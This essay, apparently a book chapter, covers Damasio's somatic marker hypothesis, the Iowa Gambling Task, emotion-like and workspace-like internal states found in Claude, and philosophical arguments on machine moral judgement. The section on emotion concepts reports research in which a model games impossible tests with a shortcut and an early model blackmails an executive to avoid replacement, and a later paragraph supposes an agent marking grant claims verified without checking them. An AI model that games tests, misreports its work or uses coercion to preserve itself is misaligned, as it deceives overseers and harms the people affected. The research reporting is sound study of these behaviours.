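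By the time of the book, Damasio's group had studied 12 patients with similar damage, all of whom had both flat emotions and poor judgement. The flat emotions may not have caused the poor judgement, because the same injury could have impaired each separately, just as a stroke can affect someone's speech and their arm. Doctors referred Elliot to Damasio because his life had fallen apart, so the group may also have missed people with the same damage who were coping well.

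An essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, draws a much stronger conclusion from Elliot's case, that a machine without feelings would never decide anything, because deciding requires wanting one outcome more than another and wanting is a feeling. Elliot is a poor example because he did make decisions. He chose a business partner, invested his savings and remarried. Damasio also describes a New York stockbroker who lost even more of his frontal lobes in an operation reported in 1932. The man kept planning his return to work and never took the simplest step towards it, but he could still play a good game of checkers, which requires repeated choices. More plausibly, emotion improves certain kinds of decision, and Damasio proposed a mechanism by which it might.

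### How a bodily response could guide a choice

Damasio called his proposal the somatic marker hypothesis, from the Greek word for body. Suppose a man is thinking about going into business with a charming stranger. He has dealt with people like this before and it ended badly, and his ventromedial prefrontal cortex has stored a link between that kind of situation and the unpleasant bodily state that followed. Imagining how the partnership might turn out sets off a similar state, perhaps a faster heartbeat and a tightening in his stomach. His brain registers the change, which acts as a warning about that option. He then drops the option or looks at it more carefully, and reasons about the ones that remain. A pleasant response would draw him towards an option in the same way.

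On this account, emotion supports reasoning by reducing the number of options a person has to reason about and by bringing lessons from past outcomes into the present choice. Elliot could imagine options and their consequences in detail, but if Damasio is right, imagining them no longer produced an emotional response.

Damasio proposed that, with experience, the brain may bypass the body and directly produce the pattern of activity that a real bodily change would have caused. He called this an "as if" mechanism. He also allowed that a somatic marker may influence a choice without the person noticing it.

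### The Iowa Gambling Task

Ordinary tests had failed to detect Elliot's problem, so Damasio's group at the University of Iowa designed a card game that was more like real life. The player gets $2,000 in play money and picks cards from four decks, one card at a time, trying to win as much as possible. Every card pays something, but some also carry a loss. The game ends after 100 cards, though players don't know this in advance. *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the payoffs card by card, which add up as follows:

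| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five of about $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

A and B are therefore the bad decks, although each card pays twice as much. They can look attractive at first. The first eight cards in deck B, for example, bring in $800 without a loss, but the ninth costs $1,250.

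In an experiment published in 1997, the Iowa group measured the electrical conductance of players' skin, which rises when they sweat, and paused the game periodically to ask what they thought was going on. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) summarises the results. Healthy players began to sweat slightly in the five seconds before choosing from a bad deck, and moved towards the good decks. On average, they had a hunch about which decks were bad by about the 50th card and could explain the game by about the 80th. The group reported that both the sweating and the better choices began before the hunch.

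Patients with ventromedial damage had normal skin responses after they won or lost, but they didn't develop these responses before risky choices, and they kept returning to the bad decks. Several of them worked out which decks were bad and still chose badly, while some healthy players chose well without ever working out the game. The researchers concluded that knowing the right choice isn't enough to make someone choose it, and that people can sometimes choose well without knowing why.

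### What players knew, and when

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, doubted that healthy players had known so little. The Iowa group had asked players to say all they knew and felt about the game, and someone with a tentative idea might not mention it when asked so broadly. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students the original questions and gave another 20 a detailed questionnaire. After the first 20 cards, and every ten after that, the second group rated each deck, estimated its wins and losses, and named the deck they would choose if they had to stay with one.

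These answers can reveal knowledge that a player hasn't put into words. Suppose a student says that a deck pays $100 a card, loses five times in ten, and loses $250 on average when it does. Then

expected result per card = 100 − (5 ÷ 10) × 250 = −25

so she has enough information to avoid the deck, whether or not she has done the sum. Maia and McClelland also judged each choice by the cards that player had seen so far. A student who has drawn eight winning cards from deck B isn't behaving foolishly when she draws a ninth.

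From the first set of questions, most students could name one of their two best decks as the best. Nearly everyone who was choosing well could give figures that justified the choice. Of the exceptions, one seemed to be choosing at random, and another had described the decks accurately in words but got the numbers wrong. Students knew the right strategy more reliably than they followed it, perhaps because some were exploring or enjoyed the risk. When Maia and McClelland used the Iowa group's original questions, they got much the same results as that group, so the difference in findings seems to come from the questions rather than the players. They also pointed out that the Iowa group's evidence that players chose well before they had any hunch had never reached statistical significance.

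Bechara and colleagues replied that emotional signals help people act on what they know, and that the hypothesis had never depended on players not knowing which decks were good. Their main evidence came from studies of patients like Elliot, whose intelligence was largely intact but whose emotional reactions were impaired. They counted the card game only as further support. The patients who understood the game and still lost fitted their account. The reply is fair to the theory, but the Iowa group had also claimed that the body guides people before they know which decks are good, and Maia and McClelland's results leave little support for that.

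The patients may instead have trouble unlearning an early preference, an explanation Maia and McClelland took from work by Fellows and Farah. The bad decks look good at first, and patients with ventromedial damage sometimes struggle with this kind of reversal even in simple tasks. Bechara and colleagues replied that many such patients do very well at card sorting, which also requires them to abandon a rule that used to work. This is evidence against the rival explanation. They also argued that reversing a preference requires a signal to stop, and that this signal is itself a somatic marker. That argument makes their hypothesis much harder to test, because if every stop signal counts as a somatic marker, any failure to stop can be explained as a missing marker.

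The skin responses are ambiguous too. Stocco and Fum (2007) mention that researchers had questioned their interpretation as early as 2002. The bad decks also have the largest wins and losses, so a player might sweat before choosing one because more money is at stake, rather than because her body has marked the deck as bad. *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* points out that the decks also differ in how often they lose, with B and D losing once in ten cards and A and C five times. A player who disliked frequent losses would favour B and D, one bad deck and one good one, and would look undecided in a study that reported only the totals for good and bad decks.

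### Later tests of the hypothesis

*Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined 15 studies and found a correlation of 0.22 between players' skin responses before a choice and how well they played. The two do seem to be linked, but a correlation of that size accounts for only about 5% of the variation in performance. The figure is also uncertain, because few of the studies reported using the standard procedures for the game or for measuring skin conductance.

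Some experiments found no such link. Fernie and Tunney (2013), in *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge*, measured skin conductance and asked players about the decks every ten cards. The players did well, but their skin responses never distinguished good decks from bad. Most players began to show partial knowledge at around the 20th card, and they didn't need to understand the game fully to play it well. *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities* reports several tests in which payoffs changed during the task. None of the tests supported the hypothesis, but according to the paper's discussion, it is too early to conclude that the hypothesis is wrong. One reason is that sweat may be a poor measure of the bodily states Damasio had in mind, which also involve the heart and the gut.

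Reviews of the whole literature have raised similar problems. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* reports objections from Dunn and colleagues and others that players may work out the best deck by thinking, that emotions may follow choices instead of preceding them, that other theories fit the same data, and that healthy players use very different strategies. Defenders reply that these problems don't refute the hypothesis, and that brain imaging and drug studies also support it. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) notes that clinicians have used the game since 2007 to assess decision-making in 13 psychiatric and neurological conditions. The game can be useful for that even if the hypothesis is false, since a test can detect a problem without revealing its cause.

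There is fairly good evidence that ventromedial damage harms decisions of this kind, but much weaker evidence that it does so by removing a bodily signal. Healthy players seem to rely a good deal on what they consciously know.

### Patients who made better investors

In 2005, some of the same Iowa researchers published an experiment in which emotional damage was an advantage. Shiv, Loewenstein and colleagues, in *Investment Behavior and the Negative Side of Emotion*, gave each participant $20 and offered 20 rounds of the same bet. In each round a participant could keep $1 or stake it on a coin toss. Heads lost the dollar and tails returned $2.50. The average return on a staked dollar is therefore

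0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $2.50 = $1.25

which is more than the dollar is worth if kept. Someone who bets every time will finish with less than $20 only if they win seven tosses or fewer, and the chance of that is about 13%.

The researchers compared 15 patients with damage to areas involved in emotion, 7 patients with damage elsewhere in the frontal lobes, and 19 healthy people:

| | Damage to emotion areas | Other frontal damage | Healthy |
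|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds in which they invested | 83.7% | 60.7% | 57.6% |
| Invested after losing a toss | 85.2% | 37.1% | 40.5% |
| Invested after winning a toss | 84.0% | 75.0% | 61.7% |
| Average final amount | $25.70 | $20.07 | $22.80 |

At first, everyone invested in most rounds. The healthy people and the patients with other brain damage became more cautious as the game went on, especially after a loss. The patients with brain damage that affected emotion kept investing in most rounds.

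The final amounts depend partly on how the coins fell, so they are less informative than they look. The patients with other damage invested slightly more often than the healthy people but ended up with $2.73 less. At their rate of investing, they should have finished with about $23 on average, so they were probably unlucky. By the same calculation, the patients with emotional damage should have finished about $1.30 ahead of the healthy people, but they actually finished $2.90 ahead. The share of rounds in which people invested is better evidence, and the patients with emotional damage clearly did better on that measure.

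It is harder to say whether those patients recognised a good bet or would have accepted almost any bet, because Shiv and colleagues didn't include a bad one. If tails had returned only $1.50, each staked dollar would have lost 25 cents on average. Had everyone invested as often as before, the patients with emotional damage would have lost about $4.20 each and the healthy people about $2.90. It seems quite possible that the patients would have kept investing, since earlier research had found that such patients take risks even when the losses are catastrophic.

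### Why the task matters

All 15 patients whose brain injuries affected emotion had done poorly on the Iowa Gambling Task. They did well at the other game despite having the same injuries, so differences between the games must be part of the explanation.

One difference between the games is whether past losses help predict future results. In the card game they do, so a strong reaction to losing $1,250 on deck B helps a player learn to avoid it. In the investment game, the last toss doesn't help predict the next one. Healthy people reacted to it anyway, so their choices varied for a reason unrelated to the value of the bet. This made their decisions worse, much as noise makes a judge's ratings less accurate than a formula based on them.

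Shiv and colleagues point to another difference between the games. Players know the odds in the investment game and can calculate what to do, but in the card game they have to discover the odds. The researchers said they didn't know whether the brain handles these two kinds of uncertainty differently, so that emotion disrupts only one of them. Comparing the two games can't settle this, because they differ in both respects.

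The same patients might also do well or badly outside the laboratory. Shiv and colleagues retell Damasio's story of a patient with ventromedial damage who came to a patch of ice while driving. Other drivers felt their cars slide, braked in panic and spun off the road. He remembered that braking was wrong and drove gently across. But he already knew a rule that fitted the situation exactly, whereas Elliot had no rule for deciding which charming people to avoid as business partners.

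Many automated decisions resemble the investment game, because people already know the options and can estimate the odds from records. Fear helps little in these decisions, and bail judges or loan officers who react to their most recent bad case may decide worse because of it. A caseworker who finds something in a file that no one has seen before faces a decision more like the card game, because she has to learn from a few results what to be wary of.

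### Deciding what to think about

In both games, the researchers had already decided what the player should consider. Outside a laboratory, people first have to work out which options and facts to consider, and emotion may help more with this than with the final choice.

Suppose someone has ten options and compares every pair of them on five points. That takes 45 × 5 = 225 comparisons. If seven of the options feel wrong at once and she drops them, only 15 comparisons remain. The reduction is much greater when the facts are open-ended. A grant file with 30 facts contains over a billion possible combinations of facts, and almost none of them matter. She can't find the important ones by rejecting the rest one at a time, because she would have to examine them all, so something has to direct her attention before she starts to reason.

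Damasio thought that somatic markers screen a person's options before the person reasons about them. He compared this idea with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of invention, in which useless combinations of ideas never enter the inventor's mind. Poincaré likened the inventor to an examiner who only questions candidates who have passed an earlier exam. In Damasio's version, a biological process does this screening, often without the person's knowledge. He had evidence for this only in personal and social decisions, and he offered the extension to mathematics and other fields as a plausible guess.

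Elliot's trouble with the documents fits this idea well. He could give good reasons for sorting by date, by size or by relevance, and could have continued all afternoon. Someone else would soon have felt bored or anxious about the time, and would have picked a method because the choice hardly mattered. Elliot's reasoning about each method may have been fine, but he seems to have lacked a sense that the question wasn't worth an afternoon.

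This may also explain why Elliot did so well in the laboratory. A tester who asks how to calm an angry spouse has already identified the problem. In his own life, Elliot had to notice that his wife was angry and that this was more urgent than the objects he was collecting.

Emotion can misdirect attention. A caseworker who is irritated by a claimant may notice every inconsistency in the file but overlook the undertaker's invoice. A decider can also limit its search without emotion, as Samuel's checkers program did with a short look ahead and a scoring formula. That worked because checkers has fixed rules and the features in the formula were enough to play well. Listing everything that could matter in a grant application would be much harder. The argument from search therefore shows that a decider needs some quick way to judge what is relevant, and that human emotion is one such way.

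### A feeling or a signal of value

Patients like Elliot appear to have lost at least two things: certain experiences, such as dread at the thought of a bad partnership, and an internal signal that makes a person less likely to choose a bad option. Because the two normally occur together, people can easily credit the experience with an effect on decisions that may come from the signal.

Damasio's theory doesn't require feeling for every decision. For him, a marker becomes a feeling only when the person is conscious of it, and he thought that many everyday decisions happen without one. His favourite example of a simple decider was the bumblebee. Worker bees learn which colours of flower are likely to contain nectar, sometimes after as few as three visits, and then land on those colours more often. Damasio described a chemical signal in the bee's brain that responds to nectar and changes how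 the bee later reacts to that colour. He called this a choice, though not a conscious one, and assumed that no feeling was involved. People disagree about whether bees have feelings, but his explanation of their choices doesn't require them to.

The experiments don't isolate feeling either. Skin conductance measures sweat, and people can sweat without noticing any emotion. Bechara and colleagues stress that being conscious of a marker is different from being conscious of which decks are good, and say that they asked about the decks. To find out whether the experience matters, researchers would need to compare people who have the same internal signals but differ in whether they feel them. If the people without the feeling chose badly, the experience would seem to contribute something of its own. None of the studies of Elliot, the card game or the investment game made this comparison.

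Elliot's case shows that a decider needs more than the right information. He knew that his plans might fail and that failure would be bad for him. Labeling an option "bad" would have given him one more fact to consider. To make up for his loss, a signal would have to change what he did, by ranking some options higher and others lower and by ending his deliberation at a sensible point. This describes the signal's function and leaves open whether anyone experiences it. If every weight in Samuel's program were zero, all positions would get the same score and the program would have no basis for choosing between moves. Restoring the weights would fix this without giving the program any feelings.

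People can question an emotion they feel, which they can't do with a signal hidden from them. A caseworker who feels uneasy about a file can ask herself why, realise that the claimant reminds her of a dishonest neighbour, and set the unease aside. She couldn't correct a bias she never noticed. This advantage comes from being able to detect the signal and question it. It would take a separate argument to show that she could do this only if the unease felt like something.

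Human brains may still need feelings to produce the right valuations, at least for decisions about friends, money or careers. If so, Elliot needed his feelings back, even if a system built differently would not need feelings at all. The studies of patients can't show whether such a system would need them, because they include only human brains.

Signals of value have different sources in bees, people and automated systems. Evolution gave bees a preference for nectar, and a person's emotional markers come from what has hurt or pleased her in the past. A caseworker who has paid for a funeral may feel a jolt of recognition when she sees several small deposits in a claimant's account in the week of a death. An automated system learns from the results its builders count as good or bad. If they record every overpayment as a failure but never find out about the people wrongly refused, the system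 will learn to refuse claims like that claimant's.

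## States inside AI models that work like emotion or awareness

Elliot, the patient who could reason but not choose, seems to have lost an internal signal that steered him away from bad options. Engineers have built similar signals into machines for decades, and researchers have more recently found others in language models that were not designed to have them. These signals are functional states, meaning they are defined by what they do, so we can study how they affect decisions without first settling whether a machine feels anything.

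### Learning what a situation is worth

In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, which are numbers recording how well things went. A reward often arrives long after the action that earned it. A value function helps by estimating how much reward will follow from each situation. The scoring formula in Samuel's checkers program worked in much the same way and helped the program avoid bad positions many moves before the game was lost.

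Whenever the program moves from a situation s to the next situation s′, it can compare what it expected with what happened:

prediction error = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward received in moving from the old situation to the new one, V(s) is the value the program had given the old situation, and V(s′) is the value it gives the new one. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A negative error means things are going worse than expected, so the program lowers V(s).

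Suppose a program handles grant claims. It leaves some deposits unexplained and refuses the claim, and a tribunal later overturns the refusal, which counts as a reward of −10. All values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects each value by half the error. Then the same thing happens with another claim:

| Claim | Step | r | V(s′) | V(s) | Prediction error | New V(s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
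| First | Deposits unexplained → claim refused | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First | Claim refused → refusal overturned | −10 | 0 | 0 | −10 | −5 |
| Second | Deposits unexplained → claim refused | 0 | −5 | 0 | −4.5 | −2.25 |
| Second | Claim refused → refusal overturned | −10 | 0 | −5 | −5 | −7.5 |

The first claim produces no error until the tribunal rules, but the second produces an error of −4.5 as soon as the program refuses it. After many such claims, the value the program assigns to leaving deposits unexplained approaches −9, and it will start asking about them if asking leads to better results.

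This looks a lot like Damasio's somatic markers, which also bring the lessons of past outcomes into a present choice. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, an AI researcher, recalled reading about a man much like Elliot, who lost his emotions through brain damage and then took hours to choose his socks. Asked what the machine-learning counterpart of emotion was, Sutskever said it should be "some kind of a value function thing". He was thinking of models that take thousands of steps to solve a problem and are graded only at the end. With a value function, a model that finds an approach hopeless after a thousand steps can learn from this immediately. He thought a teenager learning to drive does something similar, because she can sense how badly she is driving without a teacher.

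Sutskever also doubted that machine learning had a great counterpart to emotion, since value functions played no prominent role in current practice. He added that researchers can do anything without a value function that they can do with one, only more slowly. If emotion is like a value function, it would be a useful shortcut rather than a requirement. It could still matter a great deal, because a program that learns slowly from real claims will refuse more people who deserve approval while it learns.

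Value functions and prediction errors differ from emotions in several ways. A value function produces a single number, whereas fear and anger can be equally unpleasant and still lead to different actions, such as fleeing or attacking. The prediction error falls to zero once the program fully expects a bad result, but people grieve over deaths they have expected for months. Many systems also use the value function only in training, and the finished product runs without it. Its influence may persist in the product's behavior, but Elliot's problem was that he lacked such guidance at the moment of choosing.

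### Emotion concepts in Claude

Language models may have states that resemble particular emotions. An angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one, so representing emotion should help a model predict text. Developers also train the model to act as an assistant, and it may draw on what it has learned about people to do so.

Researchers at Anthropic looked for such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, began with 171 words for emotions, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character experiences that emotion. They then recorded the model's internal activity on these stories, starting at the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. This activity is a long list of numbers,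 and a "direction" is a particular pattern of change in that list:

direction for an emotion = average activity in its stories − average activity across all the emotions

They also removed patterns that were prominent in emotionally neutral texts, since these probably had nothing to do with emotion. They then used a technique called steering, which meant adding an emotion's direction to the model's activity while it was running to strengthen the emotion, or subtracting the direction to weaken it.

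The directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a cheerful user wrote that they had taken Tylenol, their pain was gone and they wanted help getting more. When the dose in the message rose from 1,000 mg to a life-threatening 8,000 mg, the "terrified" direction became more active, although the user still claimed to feel great.

To study preferences, the researchers asked the model to choose between every pair of 64 activities, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They turned the answers into Elo ratings, as used in chess. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. They then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Strengthening "blissful" raised those activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and strengthening "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale,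 an activity that the model had chosen half the time against some rival would now win about 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. Of the 35 emotions tried, those whose activation had gone with higher ratings before steering also tended to raise ratings when strengthened. The experiment measured only answers to questions about preferences, and a model might not act in line with its answers.

The cheating experiments are better evidence of how these states affect action. A shorter article with the same title (Anthropic, 2026) describes programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function to sum a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. After its correct solution proved too slow, it identified a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and wrote a shortcut that passed the tests but wouldn't work on lists without that property. The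 "desperate" direction became more active after each failure, peaked while the model was reasoning about cheating and subsided once the tests passed. Across similar tasks, strengthening "desperate" made cheating more common and strengthening "calm" made it less common.

Weakening "calm" led to cheating with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so someone reading only the text would have had no warning.

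The researchers also tested an early version of the model in a fictional company, where it learned from emails that another system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In scenarios like this, the model used blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" direction raised that rate, and strengthening "calm" lowered it. Strengthening "angry" moderately also raised it, but strengthening it a lot made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening "nervous" raised the rate too, perhaps because the model hesitated less. The released model rarely blackmails anyone, so the 22% doesn't describe its behavior. But the different effects suggest that these directions do more than track how good or bad a situation is, which is all a value function does.

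Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows that the model has any subjective experience. The directions also become active when the model writes about a fictional character or reads about a user's troubles, so an active "desperate" direction doesn't always concern the assistant. A novelist can likewise think about despair without being desperate. The direction resembles an emotion in that it changes what the model does next. It differs from a human mood because the researchers found no lasting pattern of activity that held the assistant's emotional state. The directions follow whatever emotion matters to the current passage, though the model can look back at earlier passages. Stanford's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether such findings can reveal anything about emotion in biological brains.

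### Emotion circuits in smaller models

Anthropic was studying its own product, so evidence from elsewhere is useful. Wang, Zhang and colleagues studied a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, in *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025). They wrote 480 descriptions of everyday events with good, neutral or bad outcomes and instructed the model to respond to each with anger, sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. They compared the model's activity across the six emotions and identified the components that contributed most to each.

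Switching off the two to four top-ranked neurons in each layer sharply reduced the model's internal signal for an emotion, while switching off randomly chosen ones made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues then stimulated the relevant components without telling the model which emotion to express. On new events, 99.65% of its replies had the intended tone, compared with 91.22% when they added a single direction at each layer, a method closer to Anthropic's. In a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, adding directions worked for happiness and surprise but almost never for the four negative emotions. The researchers suspect that safety training had made the model resist negative emotions.

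These results make it less likely that emotion-like machinery is unique to Claude. But they concern tone, which is weak evidence about decisions, since a clerk can write an angry letter and still decide the case fairly.

### What people can do without awareness

How well people decide without awareness may bear on whether a machine could decide well without being conscious. In a condition called blindsight, some patients with damage to the brain's main visual area say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet can guess where an object is there far more often than expected by chance. Visual information can therefore guide a choice even when the person reports no experience of it, though patients usually have to be prompted to guess.

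In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) mention several similar findings in healthy people. Some visual illusions distort how large an object looks but not how a person reaches for it. People can also fail to notice when they are given a different option from the one they chose. Even in sleep or a coma, the brain predicts the next sound from the ones just before it.

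Other abilities seem to depend on awareness. If a tone overlaps with a puff of air to the eye, people can learn to blink at the tone without being aware that the two are connected. If a second or two separates the tone from the puff, they learn to do this only if they are aware of the connection. Detecting a pattern across a whole sequence of sounds also appears to require awareness. A caseworker does something similar when she has to remember a date of death from one page to make sense of the deposits ten pages later.

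Some psychologists have claimed that people choose better between complicated options, such as cars with many features, if something distracts them from thinking about the choice. Later replications did not find this advantage. These results remove a reason to think that complex decisions are best left to unconscious thought, though they don't show that distraction makes such choices worse.

### A workspace in a language model

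Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, tries to explain this pattern. The brain contains many specialised processes that run in parallel without awareness. According to the theory, information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace where all these processes can use it. Once the date of the death is there, the caseworker can mention it, compare it with the bank statement or decide to ask about it. The workspace has little room, which is why people concentrating on one thing can miss a person in a gorilla suit. The theory is about access consciousness, which is the availability of information for report, reasoning and control. Researchers disagree about whether there is more to experience than this.

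Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude, mainly in Sonnet 4.5. Psychologists usually test awareness by asking people what they noticed, so these Anthropic researchers searched for internal patterns that made the model ready to say a particular word if the occasion arose. For each layer they calculated

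J = average of (change in final activity ÷ small change in activity at this layer)

where the average covers current and later positions in 1,000 texts. Averaging removes effects that occur only in one context. By applying J to the model's activity, they could list the words that the activity made it most disposed to say. They call the space these patterns form the J-space. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity.

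The model also uses these patterns to work out answers. When it completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears in the J-space, though it is in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 similar questions.

In another experiment, the model saw a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and the prompt stated that the latest result had made it happy or sad. It then had to repeat its last choice or switch. Words such as "repeat" appeared in the J-space after a happy result and "switch" after a sad one, and swapping the two patterns reversed the model's choice.

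Much of what the model does bypasses the J-space. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" pattern in the J-space with "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space patterns had little effect on how well the model answered multiple-choice questions or judged whether a text was positive, but it severely damaged multi-step reasoning. Performance on arithmetic problems fell much less when the model could write out its working. A written record can evidently replace some of what the workspace does, much as a caseworker can note down the date of the death instead of keeping it in mind.

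Dehaene and Naccache suggested tests that psychologists use on people. In one, people must override an automatic response, and psychologists have used such a task to argue that blindsight differs from normal conscious vision. In the version for Claude, a passage hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name either that country or a different one. When the researchers removed the "France" pattern from the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France when asked to, but it also named France about five times as often when it was supposed to name a different country. An automated decision maker might also need to override an automatic response when a file looks like an ordinary refusal but isn't one.

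The evidence has gaps. The researchers tested whether one swap would carry over to many questions about the same thing, and it did in only 76 of 192 trials. Their method can also miss ideas that take more than one token to express. The model also differs from a brain in ways that might matter. Loops between brain regions keep information active in the brain's workspace, while a language model processes each token in a single pass, although it can use what it has already written. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

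They still regard the finding as a landmark. They helped develop global workspace theory, and they hold that being conscious of something is nothing more than having it enter the workspace, so they can see Claude as having many of the ingredients of consciousness. Someone certain that Claude experiences nothing could use the same finding as an argument against their theory. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The Hugging Face article *J-Space*, which reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work neither demonstrates nor rules out subjective experience.

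A model's vivid description of its own experience is poor evidence that it has any. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of the J-space, Claude's accounts of its stream of consciousness became flat and mechanical, but so did its accounts of a person waiting by the phone for bad news. The J-space seems to supply rich descriptions of experience, whether they are about Claude or someone else.

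### Deciding without emotion

Claude Sonnet 4.5 appears to have internal states that function like emotions, though the grant software and Dawes's formulas do not. People sometimes praise automated decisions because a machine can't lose its temper with a claimant, or object to them because it can't pity her. Either way, they usually assume that nothing in the machine functions like an emotion.

Like the studies of patients, these experiments can't separate a signal from the experience of it. They therefore don't refute the view that only felt emotions are real and that machines decide without emotion. But if emotion has to be felt, its absence doesn't tell us much about how a machine will decide, because a system could feel nothing and still cut corners under pressure.

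Suppose a language-model agent has to verify 300 grant claims by evening, and the bank's records keep failing to load. If it behaved as Claude did in the programming tasks, it might mark the remaining claims as verified without checking them. Nobody has shown that this happens with grants, and the programming tests were designed to be impossible. But an agent could do this whether or not it suffers, even if its notes on each file were polite and orderly.

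Such states can also improve a decision. A signal that rises with the dose of a painkiller is information a doctor would want the system to use, and the "nervous" direction seems to have made the model less likely to resort to blackmail. Making a system as calm as possible could therefore make it worse at noticing danger.

An agency could test for both effects. It could strengthen or weaken a state while keeping the claim the same and see whether the decision changes, and it could change a relevant fact in the claim and see whether the state changes. If the system refused more of the same claims when the "desperate" direction was stronger, it would be refusing people for a reason that had nothing to do with them.

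## Whether moral judgement requires experience

Engineers might be able to stop a system from refusing more grant claims when it is under pressure. But some philosophers think a machine still couldn't make moral decisions properly, either because no program can capture moral judgement or because something that feels nothing can't act for moral reasons.

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) made two arguments of this kind against autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person directing them. They were dissatisfied with objections based on technical faults, such as poor target recognition, because engineers could eventually fix those faults. They also hoped for objections that wouldn't count equally against driverless cars.

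### Whether anyone can write moral judgement down

Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a critical discussion of the paper, sets out one of the arguments like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore, autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

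Several philosophers have argued that moral judgement can't be reduced to following rules. In 1979, John McDowell argued that however carefully someone drew up a moral code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically would seem wrong. Jonathan Dancy holds that moral judgement depends on the details of each case and not on general principles. For example, the pleasure an action gives someone usually counts in its favour, but a torturer's pleasure makes torture worse. Even people who believe in moral rules often think that applying them takes judgement. A soldier following a rule against killing civilians still has to decide whether a farmer who carries ammunition to the front counts as one.

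Premise 2 could well be right, but premise 1 is weaker because programmers don't have to give a machine its principles. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that a machine-learning system can infer principles from many example cases, and that engineers might one day copy a human brain in silicon without writing down any moral principles.

A learning system can also cope with exceptions like the torturer's pleasure. Suppose P is 1 if an action gives someone pleasure and C is 1 if the action is cruel. A plain weighted sum, like Dawes's formulas, would have to count pleasure the same way every time. But a program could also learn a weight for the combination:

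score = P − 3C − 2PC

Pleasure then raises the score of a harmless action from 0 to 1, but lowers the score of a cruel one from −3 to −4. A large neural network can learn a huge number of such combinations, even if nobody could write them out as a readable list of principles. So a machine can run on a program without following a moral code in McDowell's sense.

Learning from examples has its own limits. *On Artificial Moral Agency* (Semler, 2025) describes MedEthEx, a 2006 program for dilemmas in medical ethics. For each training case, an ethicist gave the program the correct action and an estimate of how strongly three duties applied: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. The program derived a general principle from these cases, but the principle covered only those three duties. It would treat two cases with the same three estimates identically, even if the doctor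 had promised to keep a secret in only one of them. Delphi, a 2022 system, drew its answers from information about ethics in its training data. It did better on moral tests than language models without such training, but its answers were still biased and inconsistent, and they adapted poorly to context.

These systems are old, and better data or design could reduce faults like theirs. That is a problem for Purves and colleagues, who wanted an objection that would still hold as machines improved. They reply that their view of morality and computers, if correct, applies to every future machine, and that the possibility of being mistaken doesn't change this. The reply is fair, but the argument still depends on premise 1, which learning systems have made hard to believe.

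McDowell's point matters for checking a machine. If nobody can write down everything that makes a decision right, testers have no complete specification to compare a system with. They have to rely on sample cases, and a later case may differ from all of them in some important way.

### Right actions and wrong motives

The other argument allows that a machine might choose correctly every time. It runs roughly as follows:

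1. Anyone who decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires attitudes such as beliefs and desires, which machines lack.
3. Therefore, a machine that decides to kill does not do so for the right reasons, even if it chooses the right targets.
4. Therefore, there is a serious moral objection to letting machines decide to kill.

Premise 1 comes from just war theory, which has required a right intention since Augustine. Purves and colleagues support it with examples of bad soldiers. A racist soldier might shoot only enemies he is allowed to shoot, but out of hatred. A sociopath might obey the laws of war perfectly without caring about morality. They think we would be uneasy about sending such people to war even if they never broke a rule, and more uneasy if a government recruited them as a matter of policy. In their view an autonomous weapon is like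 the sociopath, because neither responds to moral reasons.

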